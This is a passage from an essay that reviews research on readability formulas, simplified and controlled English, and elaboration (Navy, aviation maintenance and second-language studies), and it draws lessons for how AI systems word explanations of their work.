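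The scores fall as the sentences get harder, as the formula predicts, but the sentences also differ in meaning. Flesch remarked that *profound affection* leaves the reader wondering what exactly John feels, and the third sentence introduces three more women. Replacing the third sentence with the first would raise the score by 60 points but lose nearly all of its meaning.

Jahchan and colleagues find the same fault in a rewrite that a British plain-English campaign offers as a model. It replaces a ponderous sentence about "learning environments" and the "on-going learning process" with "Children need good schools if they are to learn properly". The new sentence is much easier to read, but it leaves out the idea that learning continues, as well as universities and teaching at home, which the original could cover. Readers might do better on questions about the short version because it contains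 less to get wrong. A fair test would ask readers of both versions about everything in the original.

Defenders of the formulas have a good reply to part of this. Klare and his co-workers wrote in 1969 that the scores were better treated as "rough guides" than as highly accurate values. A librarian choosing between two health pamphlets does not need to know why one is harder. As long as the pamphlets' writers were not thinking about the formula, long words and sentences are a useful warning sign. Anderson and Davison acknowledge that Klare and Chall knew the formulas left out factors such as organisation and the reader's background knowledge, and that specialists warned against using them to revise texts.

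They complain that the warnings did not work. A warning in a scholarly book is easy to overlook when the formula comes with an impressive correlation. Publishers under pressure to make a textbook easier replaced its hard words and split its long sentences because the formula measured those features. A developer who tells a language model to keep rewriting an explanation until it reaches a target score makes the same mistake.

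Flesch cannot really use Klare's defence, because he promoted the formula to writers. *The Art of Plain Talk* has a chapter called "Here's your yardstick" and an appendix on how to use the formula. In 1979 Flesch was still telling writers to raise a passage's score by shortening its sentences. He believed the formula reflected how the mind takes in a page, but that is a claim about causes, which a correlation with schoolchildren's test results cannot establish.

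Flesch did not tell people to look only at the score. His book also advised them to use active verbs, repeat important points and leave out unnecessary connecting words. Muller was puzzled that none of this was in the formula, and supposed that texts with short sentences and few affixes usually had these other qualities too. If so, the formula could be a good way to measure style, but changing only what it counted would not necessarily improve the rest. In 1947, Muller already worried that "naive popularizers" would concentrate on Flesch's three factors and produce prose that was not very readable.

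Flesch's supporters could also cite DuBay, who says publishers found that the formula could increase readership by 40 to 60 percent. This is better evidence for Flesch's advice than a correlation, because it concerns what happened when people used the formula. But readership is a count of how many people read something, and a person can read an article to the end and still misunderstand it. We also can't tell from the figure how much of the gain came from shorter words and sentences rather than other changes editors make while revising. DuBay credits better comprehension to formulas combined with good writing technique, so it is hard to say what the formula adds.

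Even as predictions, the scores are less accurate than they seem. Anderson and Davison point out that formula makers averaged the results for a whole school grade and used texts that ranged from very easy to very hard, both of which raise the correlation. In a well-known 1966 study, features of the text accounted for 80 to 85 percent of the variation. When other researchers repeated it in 1975 with seventh-graders and texts suitable for their grade, the figure fell to between 20 and 40 percent. Anderson and Davison guessed that the best formulas would explain perhaps 10 percent of the variation in individual readers' scores, though nobody had done the calculation.

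The averages also hide differences between readers. A class with reading levels from second to sixth grade may average fourth grade, but a fourth-grade book will be too hard for some students and too easy for others. The same text can also be easy for a mechanic and baffling for a lawyer who generally reads far better. Counting words or syllables can't allow for such differences, because the count is the same for every reader.

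Flesch was right that Ogden should have tested his list on readers, and his own formula was at least somewhat related to what readers understood. But he never showed that following the formula made prose easier to understand, which was the kind of proof he had demanded from Ogden. Later researchers tested this by rewriting passages to get better scores, and comprehension generally improved very little.

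## The case that organisation and prior knowledge matter more than simple words

Rewriting a text to improve its readability score often fails to make it easier to understand. Psychologists who study reading think this is because people understand a text mostly by connecting its sentences to one another and to what they already know. According to Kintsch and Rawson, readers begin by breaking sentences into small units of meaning, called propositions, and linking those that concern the same thing. Writers often leave out a link, which readers then have to infer.

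Suppose an AI agent reports, "The test failed. The disk was full." Both sentences use short, familiar words, but the reader still has to work out that the full disk made the test fail. That is hard for someone who does not know that programs need disk space. Adding *because* would save some of this work, but an easier word for *disk* would not.

These psychologists distinguish the *textbase*, a reader's grasp of what the sentences state, from the *situation model*, the reader's picture of what is going on. Someone can correctly repeat that the disk was full without knowing what to do about it. Simple words might help with the textbase, but the situation model depends heavily on what the reader already knew.

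Hardly anyone doubts that prior knowledge helps people understand a text. DuBay lists several experiments from the late 1970s, including one in which people who knew more about baseball remembered more of a baseball story. People disagree about whether easier words and shorter sentences still leave most of a text's difficulty in place.

### Eight passages in four versions

Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, tested for the US Navy whether the changes a conscientious writer makes to reach a required reading grade level also help the reader. The Navy had about 25 million pages of technical manuals and added or revised 400,000 a year, far too many to try out on sailors. Military specifications increasingly required a particular grade level instead.

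They took four stories and four expository passages from the Nelson-Denny, a standard reading test. One passage was 597 words long and the others were about 200 words each.

Duffy and U'Ren counted a word as simple if it was very common in the 1944 edition of Thorndike's word book (rated A or AA), at fourth-grade level or below on a school list by Donald Durrell, or on a list of 400 words by Edgar Dale. About 26 percent of the content words (words such as nouns and verbs, but not *the* or *of*) met none of these conditions. Duffy and U'Ren replaced them with words from the lists, except for names and eight other words that had no suitable substitute. This changed 13 percent of all the words. The words they removed averaged 3.18 syllables, and the new ones averaged 1.84.

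These passages therefore used a controlled vocabulary, which makes the study more relevant to Basic English than most readability research. But the three lists together were much longer than Ogden's and included many ordinary verbs.

To simplify the syntax, Duffy and U'Ren allowed only simple sentences with no more than two phrases. Each passage had four versions: the original, one with each change alone, and one with both. The table shows each version's average grade level on the Flesch–Kincaid formula and on Edward Fry's, both of which use syllables and sentence length.

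| Version | Words per sentence | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Fry grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| Simpler words | 22.0 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

One of the passages describes Spanish soldiers creeping out of a city at night. In the version with simpler words, "obscurity" became "darkness" and a "solitary corpse" became a "single dead body". Most of the replacements are sensible, but a few lose some of the meaning. The *van*, or front, of the army became a "look-out", and the *causeway* became a "highway". At the end, the soldiers expect to be safer once they reach the opposite shore. That makes sense on a causeway, a raised road across water, but is puzzling on a highway. Using a more common word can break the connection between two sentences even if nothing else in them changes.

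Duffy and U'Ren also tried to test simplification under the conditions where it was most likely to help. In 1976 George Klare had proposed that an easier version might make no difference to readers who were highly motivated, knew the subject or had plenty of time. He thought a writer needed to change both words and sentences enough to bring the text from above the readers' level to below it. Duffy and U'Ren tested male Navy recruits in San Diego, mostly aged 17 to 20, who had no special reason to care about the passages or know their subjects.

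### What the recruits understood

In the first experiment, 230 recruits looked at the questions, read the passage once at 100 words a minute, and then answered the questions. Duffy and U'Ren called this "reading to do", because it resembles looking something up in a manual. Simpler words raised the average score from 60.0 to 63.3 percent, or about one more correct answer out of 36. The difference was statistically significant, but the weaker half of the readers, who might be expected to benefit most, gained only about one point from simpler words. Their typical reading level was grade 8.7. They did slightly worse with both words and sentences simplified than with the originals.

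The recruits may have had enough time to struggle through the hard versions, so the second experiment used the test's normal time limit, which was so tight that half of the 571 recruits answered none of the last ten questions. The weakest readers scored 26.0 percent with the original words and 30.7 percent with the simpler ones. Full simplification took the passages from about three grades above these readers' level to about two below it, as Klare recommended, but still made little difference.

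People can often answer multiple-choice questions without reading the passage, so the third experiment used a cloze test, with 124 participants and two of the passages. Cloze tests may favour predictable wording, yet participants scored only 1.5 points higher on the fully simplified passages than on the originals, a difference that could easily be chance. Accepting synonyms as correct answers did not change the result. Each version had only 31 readers, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have detected a large one.

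The fourth experiment repeated the first, except that the 244 recruits did not see the questions until they had read the passage and put it away. They had to remember whatever seemed important, which Duffy and U'Ren called "reading to learn". The stronger readers again gained almost nothing. The weaker readers scored 13 percent higher with simpler words, the only improvement Duffy and U'Ren thought large enough to matter in practice. Simplifying the sentences as well reduced the gain.

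The need to remember the passage explains this gain better than the wording of the questions does. Duffy and U'Ren also used the simpler words in the questions, which may have made them easier for these readers to understand. But the first experiment used the same questions, and the weaker readers gained only about a point. Duffy and U'Ren suggested that remembering a text forces readers to organise it, and that familiar words may make this easier because readers associate more things with them.

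They were guessing about the mechanism, but an earlier experiment by Fass and Schumacher (1978) fits their explanation. Easier text helped readers who did not know what they would have to learn. The benefit shrank or disappeared when the researchers gave readers a reason to think harder about the text or told them how to do so. Good questions to keep in mind while reading might therefore help a reader as much as easier vocabulary does.

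This distinction matters for explanations from AI systems. Someone who checks an agent's on-screen summary to see whether it ran all the tests is reading to do, and Duffy and U'Ren's results give little reason to expect simpler words to help much. Someone who reads about an unfamiliar system in the morning and has to judge its work in the afternoon relies more on memory, so simpler words might help, particularly if that person reads poorly. DuBay fairly objects that technical work often mixes the two kinds of reading, since people use instructions to learn a skill they will repeat.

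### Why the grade level still predicted the scores

Duffy and U'Ren next compared the eight passages with one another. Recruits did worse on original passages with higher grade levels, with a correlation of −0.70 in the first experiment and −0.57 in the fourth, so the formula was a reasonable guide to which passages were hard. But lowering a passage's grade level had done almost nothing to make it easier.

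These two results are compatible. The original passages ranged from grade 8.2 to 16.6 and differed in subject and organisation as well as wording. Duffy and U'Ren suspected, much as Muller had in 1947, that writers who use simple words and sentences also tend to organise their material well.

Even after the full rewrite, which simplified both words and sentences, recruits had more trouble with passages that had higher grades. The rewritten passages ranged only from grade 3.4 to grade 8.2, but the correlations were −0.77 and −0.84.

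All of these figures are rough because there were only eight passages. In the version with simpler words alone, the correlation nearly disappeared, at −0.20 and −0.07. One passage rose from grade 13.3 to grade 15.4 when its words were simplified, presumably because some of the replacements took several words and made the sentences longer. Replacing words with Basic English can lengthen sentences in the same way.

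Duffy and U'Ren concluded that a formula could not correctly rank rewritten texts by difficulty, because simpler words had helped readers most but improved the score least. This is slightly unfair to the formulas as a group, since simpler words lowered the grade on Fry's formula more than simpler sentences did. But both formulas gave the best score to the fully simplified version, and in the fourth experiment the weaker readers did worse on that version than on the one with simpler words alone.

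### The earlier record

These results were not very surprising. In his 1963 survey, Klare had found only six controlled experiments on the difficulty of words or sentences. Only one, on vocabulary, had a positive result.

Duffy and U'Ren describe several other studies. In 1962, Edmund Coleman rewrote part of a psychology textbook in two versions, one with sentences averaging 38.6 words and the other 15.4, and comprehension differed only marginally. In 1974, Siegel, Lautman and Burkett simplified technical material by 3.5 grades and found a marginal benefit in one of three experiments. Kniffin and colleagues found no benefit in 1979, even when the simplified text was four grades below the readers' level.

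Tuinman and Brady (1973) left the text unchanged and taught readers its unfamiliar words. The readers' knowledge of the vocabulary improved by 20 percent, but they understood the text no better. This counts against the view that unfamiliar words are the main obstacle to understanding, though it does not prove that they are harmless, because readers may still be slow to recognise words they have just learned.

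Klare's later review was much more favourable to simplification. DuBay reports that of the 36 experiments Klare examined in 1976, 19 found that an easier version improved comprehension or memory, six had mixed results and 11 found no effect. Klare blamed most of the failures on test conditions, such as generous time limits or rewards that made people try harder. But he supposed that in the successful experiments the researchers had, "probably with considerable effort", changed the underlying causes of difficulty, which involves more than replacing words and shortening sentences.

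Bruce, Rubin and Starr (1981), in *Why Readability Formulas Fail*, were unimpressed by the tally, pointing to Klare's own observation that journals are more likely to report positive results. Klare had also looked at studies of whether formula scores agreed with readers' performance, and only half of those that measured comprehension rather than reading speed found agreement.

Klare's conditions are plausible, but they make it easy to explain away a failure afterwards. A critic can nearly always say that readers were too interested or had too much time. Duffy and U'Ren tried to meet the conditions in advance, so their study is stronger evidence than another null result would be.

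### When the score becomes the target

Bruce and his co-authors wanted to know what happens when writers try to get a good score. One of their examples came from a passage about trees that a publisher had adapted for schools. The original said that after a fire "the tree will heal its own wounds by growing new bark". The adapted version ended the sentence at *wounds* and said in a new one that the tree would grow new bark over the burned part.

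Applying the Flesch–Kincaid formula to the complete sentences shows why a publisher might like the change. The original has 23 words and 29 syllables:

0.39 × 23 + 11.8 × (29 ÷ 23) − 15.59 = 8.3

The new version has 24 words in two sentences, and still 29 syllables:

0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × (29 ÷ 24) − 15.59 = 3.3

The grade drops by five although the vocabulary is practically the same. The missing word is *by*, which showed that the new bark is how the tree heals. An adult will probably guess this, but a child who does not know what bark does may think the healing and the new bark are two separate events. An AI agent that shortened its sentences to reach a target grade could lose connections in the same way. "I skipped the test because the server was down" would become two statements, and the reader would have to guess whether one was the reason for the other.

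Formulas can also miss difficulty that has nothing to do with wording. Bruce and colleagues mention *Don't Forget the Bacon*, a picture book scored at grade 2.7. A boy repeats his mother's shopping list, sometimes to remember it and sometimes to find out where he went wrong. Some fourth-graders find the book hard because they cannot tell which he is doing. *The Error of Using Readability Formulas for Research and Practice* (Giles, 2026) cites a more extreme case from 1980, in which two formulas rated Plato's *Parmenides*, a notoriously difficult dialogue about whether reality is one or many, as suitable for fourth- to eighth-graders.

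Extreme examples are easy to find for almost any measure, and a readability formula can still be useful on average. A more serious problem, as Bruce and his co-authors noted, is that the formulas assume a text is "honestly written" and not aimed at a score. By 1979, two thirds of the US states that required clear writing in consumer documents had specified a formula score.

Giles found that technical writers had objected to the formulas for more than sixty years, mainly because a formula doesn't account for who will use the document. None of the articles he reviewed tested this with an experiment. The writers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the Navy results, although it reflects the experience of people whose job is to make manuals usable.

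### Testing organisation and knowledge

The evidence so far mostly shows that easier words and shorter sentences did little to help readers understand. Supporters of the organisation view also have to show that better organisation helps more.

Researchers who study how texts are organised usually look at *cohesion*, the extent to which a text spells out how its ideas are connected. Writers can increase cohesion within a few sentences by adding words such as *because* or by repeating a noun instead of using *it*. They can increase it across a whole text with features such as headings and opening sentences that announce the topic.

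In 1996 Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch, Nancy Butler Songer and Walter Kintsch published two experiments on science texts. In the first, junior high school students understood a biology text better when it had clear overall organisation and more explanation. The second used four versions of a text that varied in cohesion between neighbouring sentences and across the whole text. Readers who knew little about the subject did better with the more cohesive versions. Readers who knew more did better with the least cohesive version on questions that tested understanding rather than memory of the text.

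McNamara and her co-authors thought the knowledgeable readers benefited because they had to work out the missing connections. Mercado (2022), in *how less clarity could improve active processing*, suggests that editors of educational texts might leave out some words like "therefore" so that students make the connection themselves.

Leaving some connections for knowledgeable readers to work out could be good advice for a textbook, whose author knows which connection is right. It would be risky in an AI system's account of its own work. Knowledgeable readers would fill the gap with the most sensible reason for what the system did, which might not be the actual one, and readers who knew more would come up with more convincing reasons.

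The 1996 finding has not held up consistently. *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, 2020), which McNamara co-wrote, tested it on 511 high school students. After taking tests of what they already knew, the students read texts and answered questions about either ecosystems or women's suffrage, in a version with high or low cohesion. On ecosystems, they averaged 46.1 percent with high cohesion and 45.3 percent with low; on women's suffrage, they averaged 33.9 and 34.4 percent. Once the researchers adjusted for differences in the students' knowledge, cohesion made a small difference on women's suffrage and none on ecosystems. Knowledgeable students showed no sign of doing better with the less cohesive texts on either topic.

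McCarthy and colleagues suggested that they might have added connections in places the questions did not cover. That is quite possible, but defenders of simple words make the same kind of excuse for their own null results. *Students' genre expectations and the effects of text cohesion on reading comprehension* reports a more encouraging result for organisation. Cohesion across the whole text helped students who expected to read an informative text, and weaker readers tended to gain most. This cohesion did not help students who expected literature, and extra links between neighbouring sentences had no general effect.

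The evidence for prior knowledge is much stronger. In McCarthy and colleagues' study, what students already knew clearly predicted how well they did. On ecosystems, conceptual knowledge predicted scores better than factual knowledge did, and factual knowledge predicted them better than topic vocabulary. On women's suffrage, topic vocabulary predicted scores about as well as conceptual knowledge.

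People usually pick up words like *suffrage* by learning about the subject, so a vocabulary test is partly a test of knowledge. The finding that students who knew the topic's words understood more is therefore not clear evidence for using simple words. Replacing *suffrage* with *the right to vote* would tell a student what the term means, but not who lacked that right or why anyone opposed giving it to them.

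What readers already know also affects how much an easier text helps them. DuBay describes a 1955 Air Force study of 989 enlisted men, in which Klare and his co-workers rewrote training texts at about grades 7, 12 and 16 while keeping all the technical terms. The men read the easier versions faster and remembered more of them, but those who already knew a lot about the subject gained little or nothing. Entin and Klare found something similar in 1985 with 66 psychology students who read encyclopedia passages. The easier versions gave more help to students who knew less about the topic and were less interested in it.

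Specialists and beginners can receive the same AI explanation, and these results suggest that it is unlikely to suit both equally well. A beginner may need a sentence of background more than an easier synonym. Adding that sentence makes the explanation longer for everyone else, unless the system first checks what the reader knows.

### What simple words can still do

Leslie Olsen and Rod Johnson argued in 1989 that Duffy and U'Ren had damaged the passages while simplifying them. Splitting the long sentences introduced new grammatical subjects, so a passage about the Spaniards became a series of remarks about the street, the city and the enemy. Olsen and Johnson thought this harm had cancelled out the benefit of easier language. DuBay agrees and calls the rewritten passages "disjointed and stilted".

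The criticism of the short sentences is fair. "A sprinkling rain added to the darkness. It fell without a break" is tiring to read after a few lines. But the criticism does not explain why simpler words alone helped so little, because the version with only simpler words kept the original sentences almost intact. It also supports the view that DuBay is arguing against, because if losing track of the Spaniards can cancel a six-grade improvement in readability, organisation matters a great deal.

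DuBay has a better argument about how large a benefit has to be. Duffy complained in 1985 that when the text was made more than eight grades easier, the Air Force men's comprehension improved by only 8 percent, which he did not think worth the effort. DuBay replied that reading researchers are usually glad to detect any improvement, and that studies of headings, diagrams, cohesion and most other aids to reading have had inconsistent results too. For a manual that thousands of mechanics will use, an 8 percent improvement could easily justify an editor's time. Rewriting takes much less effort with a language model, so even a small average gain might be worthwhile if the new version is still accurate.

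DuBay also notes that Walter Kintsch, who had criticised the formulas in the 1970s, later accepted that vocabulary and sentence length were the strongest predictors of difficulty. His concession is less important than it sounds, because Duffy and U'Ren did not dispute that the formulas predict difficulty.

An experiment with jurors shows that changing the language can help considerably. In 1979 Robert Charrow, a lawyer, and Veda Charrow, a linguist, played recorded jury instructions to people called for jury duty in Maryland and asked them to explain each one in their own words. The wording caused more trouble than the complexity of the legal ideas, which lawyers had rated. When the Charrows rewrote the instructions, understanding rose from 45 to 59 percent.

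This result suggests that difficult content is not always to blame for poor understanding. But besides changing the vocabulary, the Charrows dealt with misplaced phrases, negatives, passive verbs and poor organisation, and by another researcher's count they shortened the sentences by 35 percent. Their result is therefore good evidence for free simplification by skilled editors, but little evidence about whether a word list helps.

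The Navy passages may also have been a poor test of vocabulary, because they contained few words that readers needed but did not know. Most recruits had finished high school and could probably follow a story about soldiers at night without being sure of *intermission* or *dusky*. Duffy and U'Ren accepted that simplification could work when readers did not know a large share of the words, the sentences were extremely complex and the task required more than looking something up. A new user reading an AI system's technical explanation may be in that position, as may someone still learning English. Later tests of controlled language on aircraft documents included foreign readers for this reason.

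Readers who have trouble with ordinary text are another exception. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024) reports that texts simplified by hand were noticeably easier for such readers on most measures. As with the jury instructions, the writers could change more than the words, so Duffy and U'Ren's fourth experiment is still the best evidence here that simpler words help by themselves. But it had only about 30 weaker readers for each version, and simpler words helped them only when they had to answer from memory.

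## Tests of controlled English on technicians and foreign readers

A fixed word list should help most when its readers know little other English and have a good reason to learn the words on it. Aircraft maintenance nearly meets both conditions. English is the working language of the trade, but *The case of English for aviation maintenance* says about 80 percent of technicians worldwide are not native speakers. A technician who misreads an instruction can endanger an aircraft, so the industry has more reason than most to control its English.

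### How Simplified Technical English works

European aerospace manufacturers introduced the language in the mid-1980s as Simplified English. It became an official specification called Simplified Technical English in 2005, according to Maintworld's *The Role of Simplified Technical English in Aviation Maintenance*. It combines writing rules with a dictionary of approved words. Macmillan's *Understanding Simplified English for Nonnative Speakers* puts the vocabulary of such languages at about 1,000 words, the same as Basic English with its extra science words.

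Each approved word has only one meaning. *Right*, for example, means the opposite of *left*, so a writer who means "correct" must use another word. Words in Basic often had several meanings, as West complained. In an AI agent's report, the rule might mean that *test* always refers to running the code and never to reading it through.

The writing rules limit sentences to 20 words in instructions and 25 in descriptions, and they favour active verbs. Writers may add technical names, because a paraphrase in common words would not reliably identify a particular valve. A manual's full vocabulary is therefore much larger than the dictionary, a point Swadesh also made about Basic, but mechanics usually know the names of the parts already. Orlando Chiarello, who chaired the group that maintains the standard, told the Flight Safety Foundation (2007) that the standard was "sometimes difficult for the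 writer" and that its purpose was to make instructions clear and unambiguous.

The manufacturers adopted Simplified English before anyone had tested it on readers. Jahchan and colleagues quote a critic, D. E. Hinson, who asked in 1988 what readability research it was based on and whether anyone had studied the manuals in use. Flesch had made the same complaint about Basic, but this time researchers responded with five studies between 1995 and 1998.

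### Trials with aircraft instructions

Shubert and colleagues (1995) gave students one of two maintenance procedures, in ordinary or Simplified English, and tested how well they understood it and could find information in it. Simplified English improved scores on the more complex procedure. Non-native speakers seemed to gain more than native speakers, but the two groups were too unequal in size for a proper comparison.

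Chervak, Drury and Ouellette then tested 175 licensed technicians at eight US airline maintenance sites for *Simplified English for Aircraft Workcards* (1996). A work card is the instruction sheet for one maintenance job. The researchers used four real cards that Boeing had written in ordinary maintenance English and later revised. Each technician read one version of one card and answered about 20 questions. The wording of the questions favoured neither version. For example, where the old card had "Do-Not-Operate identifier" and the new one had "Do-Not-Operate tag", the question used "marker".

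The Federal Aviation Administration's *Phase VI Progress Report* (1996) gives the percentage of wrong answers:

| | Ordinary English | Simplified English |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cards | 17 | 19 |
| Difficult cards | 18 | 11 |
| Native speakers (157) | 17 | 15 |
| Non-native speakers (18) | 31 | 13 |
| All technicians (175) | 18 | 14 |

On the difficult cards, Simplified English prevented more than a third of the errors. On the easy ones it prevented none.

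Chervak, Drury and Ouellette reported that comprehension improved significantly overall, but the longer government report gives weaker support for this. In its main analysis, which accounted for the technician's age and which card they had read, the overall difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.073, where the usual limit is 0.05). It was significant only in a separate analysis that split the technicians by native language and ignored the card.

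That second analysis also produced the report's most impressive figure, a rise in accuracy from 76 to 86 percent. Those numbers are averages that give native and non-native speakers equal weight, although one group had 18 people and the other had 157. Accuracy among all the technicians rose from 82 to 86 percent.

The gain among non-native speakers was large, from about six wrong answers each to fewer than three. But only nine of them read each version, so two or three weak readers in one group could account for much of the difference.

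The two studies that tested only non-native speakers suggest a smaller benefit. *The use of Simplified English to improve task comprehension* (Eckert, 1997) tested 148 students, mechanics and instructors from aviation schools in Mexico, using task cards and questions from Boeing. They did somewhat better with Simplified English, but the difference was not significant. In the US study, Simplified English seemed to more than halve foreign readers' errors. A sample of 148 should have been enough to show an effect that large, unless many participants knew too little English to follow either version.

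Stewart (1998), in *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures*, tested only 41 students, who came from 21 countries and were taking electronics courses in British Columbia. Each read a single procedure. Again, comprehension was slightly but not significantly better with Simplified English, and weaker readers seemed to benefit more than stronger ones. Both results favoured Simplified English, so it may still help foreign readers, but they suggest that the usual gain is well below the 18 points in the airline study.

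The fifth study, Chervak's master's thesis (1996), tested how well people carried out a maintenance procedure. According to Jahchan and colleagues, it found no significant advantage for Simplified English. But a journal article by Chervak and Drury, which may well describe the same experiment, does report an advantage. Experienced and inexperienced participants did an easy and a difficult job on a small engine, following instructions in the original English, Simplified English or a hybrid of the two. They made the fewest errors with Simplified English and the most with the hybrid. The usual count of two studies in favour and three showing no significant benefit is therefore less certain.

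It is not obvious why the hybrid did harm. Perhaps readers come to rely on each word having one meaning and misunderstand the text when the writer breaks that rule. If so, an AI system that usually kept to its word list could mislead readers more than one with no list.

None of the five studies found that Simplified English saved time. In the airline study, technicians were faster with it on two cards and slower on the other two. They made fewer mistakes with it on the difficult cards but did not rate its English as simpler, so asking them which version was simpler would not have revealed the improvement.

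Irina Temnikova's 2012 doctoral research on a different controlled language, for emergency instructions, had a similar result. Jahchan and colleagues report that the controlled language helped with some texts but had no significant effect overall or on response times.

### When a message is too short

Cockpit warnings restrict language much more than maintenance manuals do. Screens are small and pilots may have only seconds to react, so designers cut messages to a few key words. In 1976 Carol Simpson tested this at NASA's Ames Research Center by playing synthesized speech warnings to pilots. Some warnings had two words, such as "fuel low", and others put the same words into a sentence, such as "The fuel pressure is low".

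Pilots responded about one second sooner to the sentences, even though the sentences took longer to play, and found the key words in them about 20 percent more intelligible. In a parallel NASA study, Sandra Hart found that sentences seemed to demand less attention. The pilots' explanation was that the extra words gave them more time to understand the important ones.

Synthesized speech was hard to make out in 1976, and the surrounding words would have helped pilots guess what they had misheard. Someone reading a screen does not have that problem. The longer messages could also be more specific, as in "The fuel pressure is low" instead of "Fuel low," which might refer to the amount of fuel. Still, Simpson's result is a good reason not to assume that the shortest message is the quickest to understand.

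Jahchan and her co-authors, two of whom worked for Airbus, thought the same might be true of written messages. Airbus's cockpit language is so abbreviated that pilots need training to read it. The researchers designed an experiment to measure how restoring the missing grammar affected speed and accuracy, starting with people who were not pilots. They hypothesized that everyone, including foreign speakers, has had more practice with ordinary sentences than with a code.

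### Simplifying a text or adding to it

If a few extra words can help a pilot, they might help a foreign reader too. Teachers call it *elaboration* when a writer keeps the difficult words and adds an explanation.

Yano, Long and Ross published the best-known comparison of simplification and elaboration in 1994. *Simplification or Elaboration?* (Ross, Long and Yano, 1991), an earlier version, gives the details. In one example, a student named Paco works at night to "support his family". The simplified version says he had to "make money for his family". The elaborated version says he worked "to earn money to support his family", so a reader who does not know *support* can guess its meaning.

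The study included 483 students at Japanese universities and junior colleges, who had all taken English lessons for eight years. Each student read 13 passages in one of three versions and had 70 minutes to answer 30 multiple-choice questions. The scores below are adjusted for small differences in the groups' knowledge of English grammar.

| | Original | Simplified | Elaborated |
|---|---|---|---|
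| Total words | 1,563 | 1,614 | 2,458 |
| Words per sentence | 23.7 | 12.2 | 27.6 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 12.8 | 7.5 | 14.0 |
| Average score out of 30 | 18.3 | 19.5 | 18.9 |

Only the difference between the simplified and original versions was significant. Lowering the reading level by more than five grades raised scores by just over one question, about the same gain that simpler words produced among Navy recruits who read with the questions in mind.

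Ross and colleagues emphasised that the elaborated version did not do significantly worse than the simplified one, although its grade level was 6.5 higher. They thought this was remarkable because its readers had to read half as much text again in the same time. The result is a fair argument against judging texts by their grade level. But the elaborated version did not do significantly better than the original either, so the overall scores don't show whether elaboration helped.

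The results also depended on the kind of question. On questions about facts stated in the text, readers of both rewritten versions did better than readers of the original. On questions that required an inference, readers of the elaborated version did best, with 33 percent correct, against 24 percent for the original and 26 percent for the simplified text. But there were only two inference questions, each with four possible answers, so readers of the original and simplified texts did about as well as if they had guessed. Two questions that hard are a poor basis for a general claim about inference. A more reliable result would be important for people who judge an AI system's work, because they often have to notice what a statement implies.

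Elaboration, meaning added repetition and paraphrase, has better support from earlier studies. Ross and colleagues reviewed 16 experiments on foreign listeners and readers and found that elaborated versions consistently improved comprehension. But most of these experiments used speech, and several combined elaboration with simpler language or slower delivery.

### A word list based partly on Ogden's

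The Japanese passages used simpler words but no fixed list. Gardner and Hansen (2007) came closer to testing Ogden's idea in *Effects of Lexical Simplification During Unaided Reading of English Informational Texts*. They used Global Basic English, a list of 1,472 word families (a family is a word with its endings and obvious derivatives). Most of the list came from words on at least two of three existing lists, one of which was Ogden's.

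In 12 paragraphs about gardening, a computer marked every word that was not on the list, and the researchers replaced the marked words where they could. *Altered* became *changed*, and "good drainage" became "good ways for the water to leave". They kept *beans* because "long green plants that people eat" would not have helped readers.

The 135 learners of English rated how much of each paragraph they understood on a scale from 1 to 6. The ratings for the six paragraphs added up to 29.0 for the simplified versions and 27.0 for the originals. On average, learners circled 12 unknown words in the simplified versions and 20 in the originals.

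These measures cover perceived ease and vocabulary, but nobody asked the learners what the paragraphs said. Gardner and Hansen defended this choice on the grounds that multiple-choice questions are themselves a reading test. That is reasonable, but a rating is still not evidence of comprehension. One paragraph told gardeners to keep soil *pests* out of anything they added to the garden, and the simplified version changed this to soil *insects*. A learner could know every word of the simplified version, rate it a 6 and still bring in slugs, which are pests but not insects.

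Beginners circled about 41 unknown words in the original texts and still circled about 30 in the simplified versions. Common words are easy only for readers who have learned them, and many of these beginners had not learned the words on the list.

### Which readers gain

Crossley, Yang and McNamara (2014), in *What's so simple about simplified texts?*, tested comprehension by giving 48 Spanish-speaking students in Mexico the opening paragraphs of nine news articles. Each student read three in the original, three in an intermediate version and three in a beginners' version, and answered four true-or-false questions on each. Average scores were 72 percent on the originals, 76 percent on the intermediate texts and 81 percent on the beginners' texts. Students with weaker English had more trouble than the others with the originals, but the two groups scored about the same on the simplified texts.

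The simplified texts came from a teaching website whose writers used their own judgement, not a word list. The beginners' versions used more common words than the originals and repeated nouns from one sentence to the next much more often. The result therefore supports simplifying text without a word list, but provides little evidence about controlled vocabulary.

The students also read the beginners' texts faster per word, at 603 milliseconds compared with 635, though this difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for reading skill. Even without that adjustment, the faster pace would not have saved time, because the beginners' texts were longer. They averaged 150 words and the originals 129, so at those speeds a beginners' text would take about 90 seconds to read and an original about 82.

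Readers with weaker English usually seem to gain more, as they did in Stewart's study. In a 1987 experiment by Tsang with 401 pupils, simplified and elaborated texts helped the ninth- and tenth-graders but not the older pupils. Crossley and colleagues describe an exception, a 2001 study by Oh in which simplification significantly helped the more proficient readers but not the less proficient ones. The weaker readers may have found even the simplified passages too hard.

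Fluent readers gain much less. In *Linguistic Simplification*, Stansfield (2002) reports that he and Charlene Rivera put simplified science questions into Delaware's state tests for fourth- and sixth-graders. The 11,306 pupils the state did not class as having limited English scored about the same on the simplified questions as on the originals. Only 109 pupils with limited English took part, too few to show whether the simpler wording helped them.

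People with limited English can also read a translation instead of simplified English. Drury and Ma (2005), in *Language error in aviation maintenance*, tested several changes to work documents on 254 maintenance staff in Chinese-speaking countries. Only a Chinese translation made a significant difference, making staff about 10 percent faster with much the same accuracy.

Translation does not always work better than simplified English. Stansfield cites a 1998 study by Abedi and others in which 1,400 California eighth-graders did best on mathematics questions in simplified English and worst on a Spanish version, whether or not their English was limited. This may be because the pupils had learned mathematics in English. Still, a language model can explain its work in Chinese as easily as in English, so a developer should have a good reason before giving Chinese mechanics an explanation limited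 to a vocabulary of 1,000 English words.

### Words or grammar

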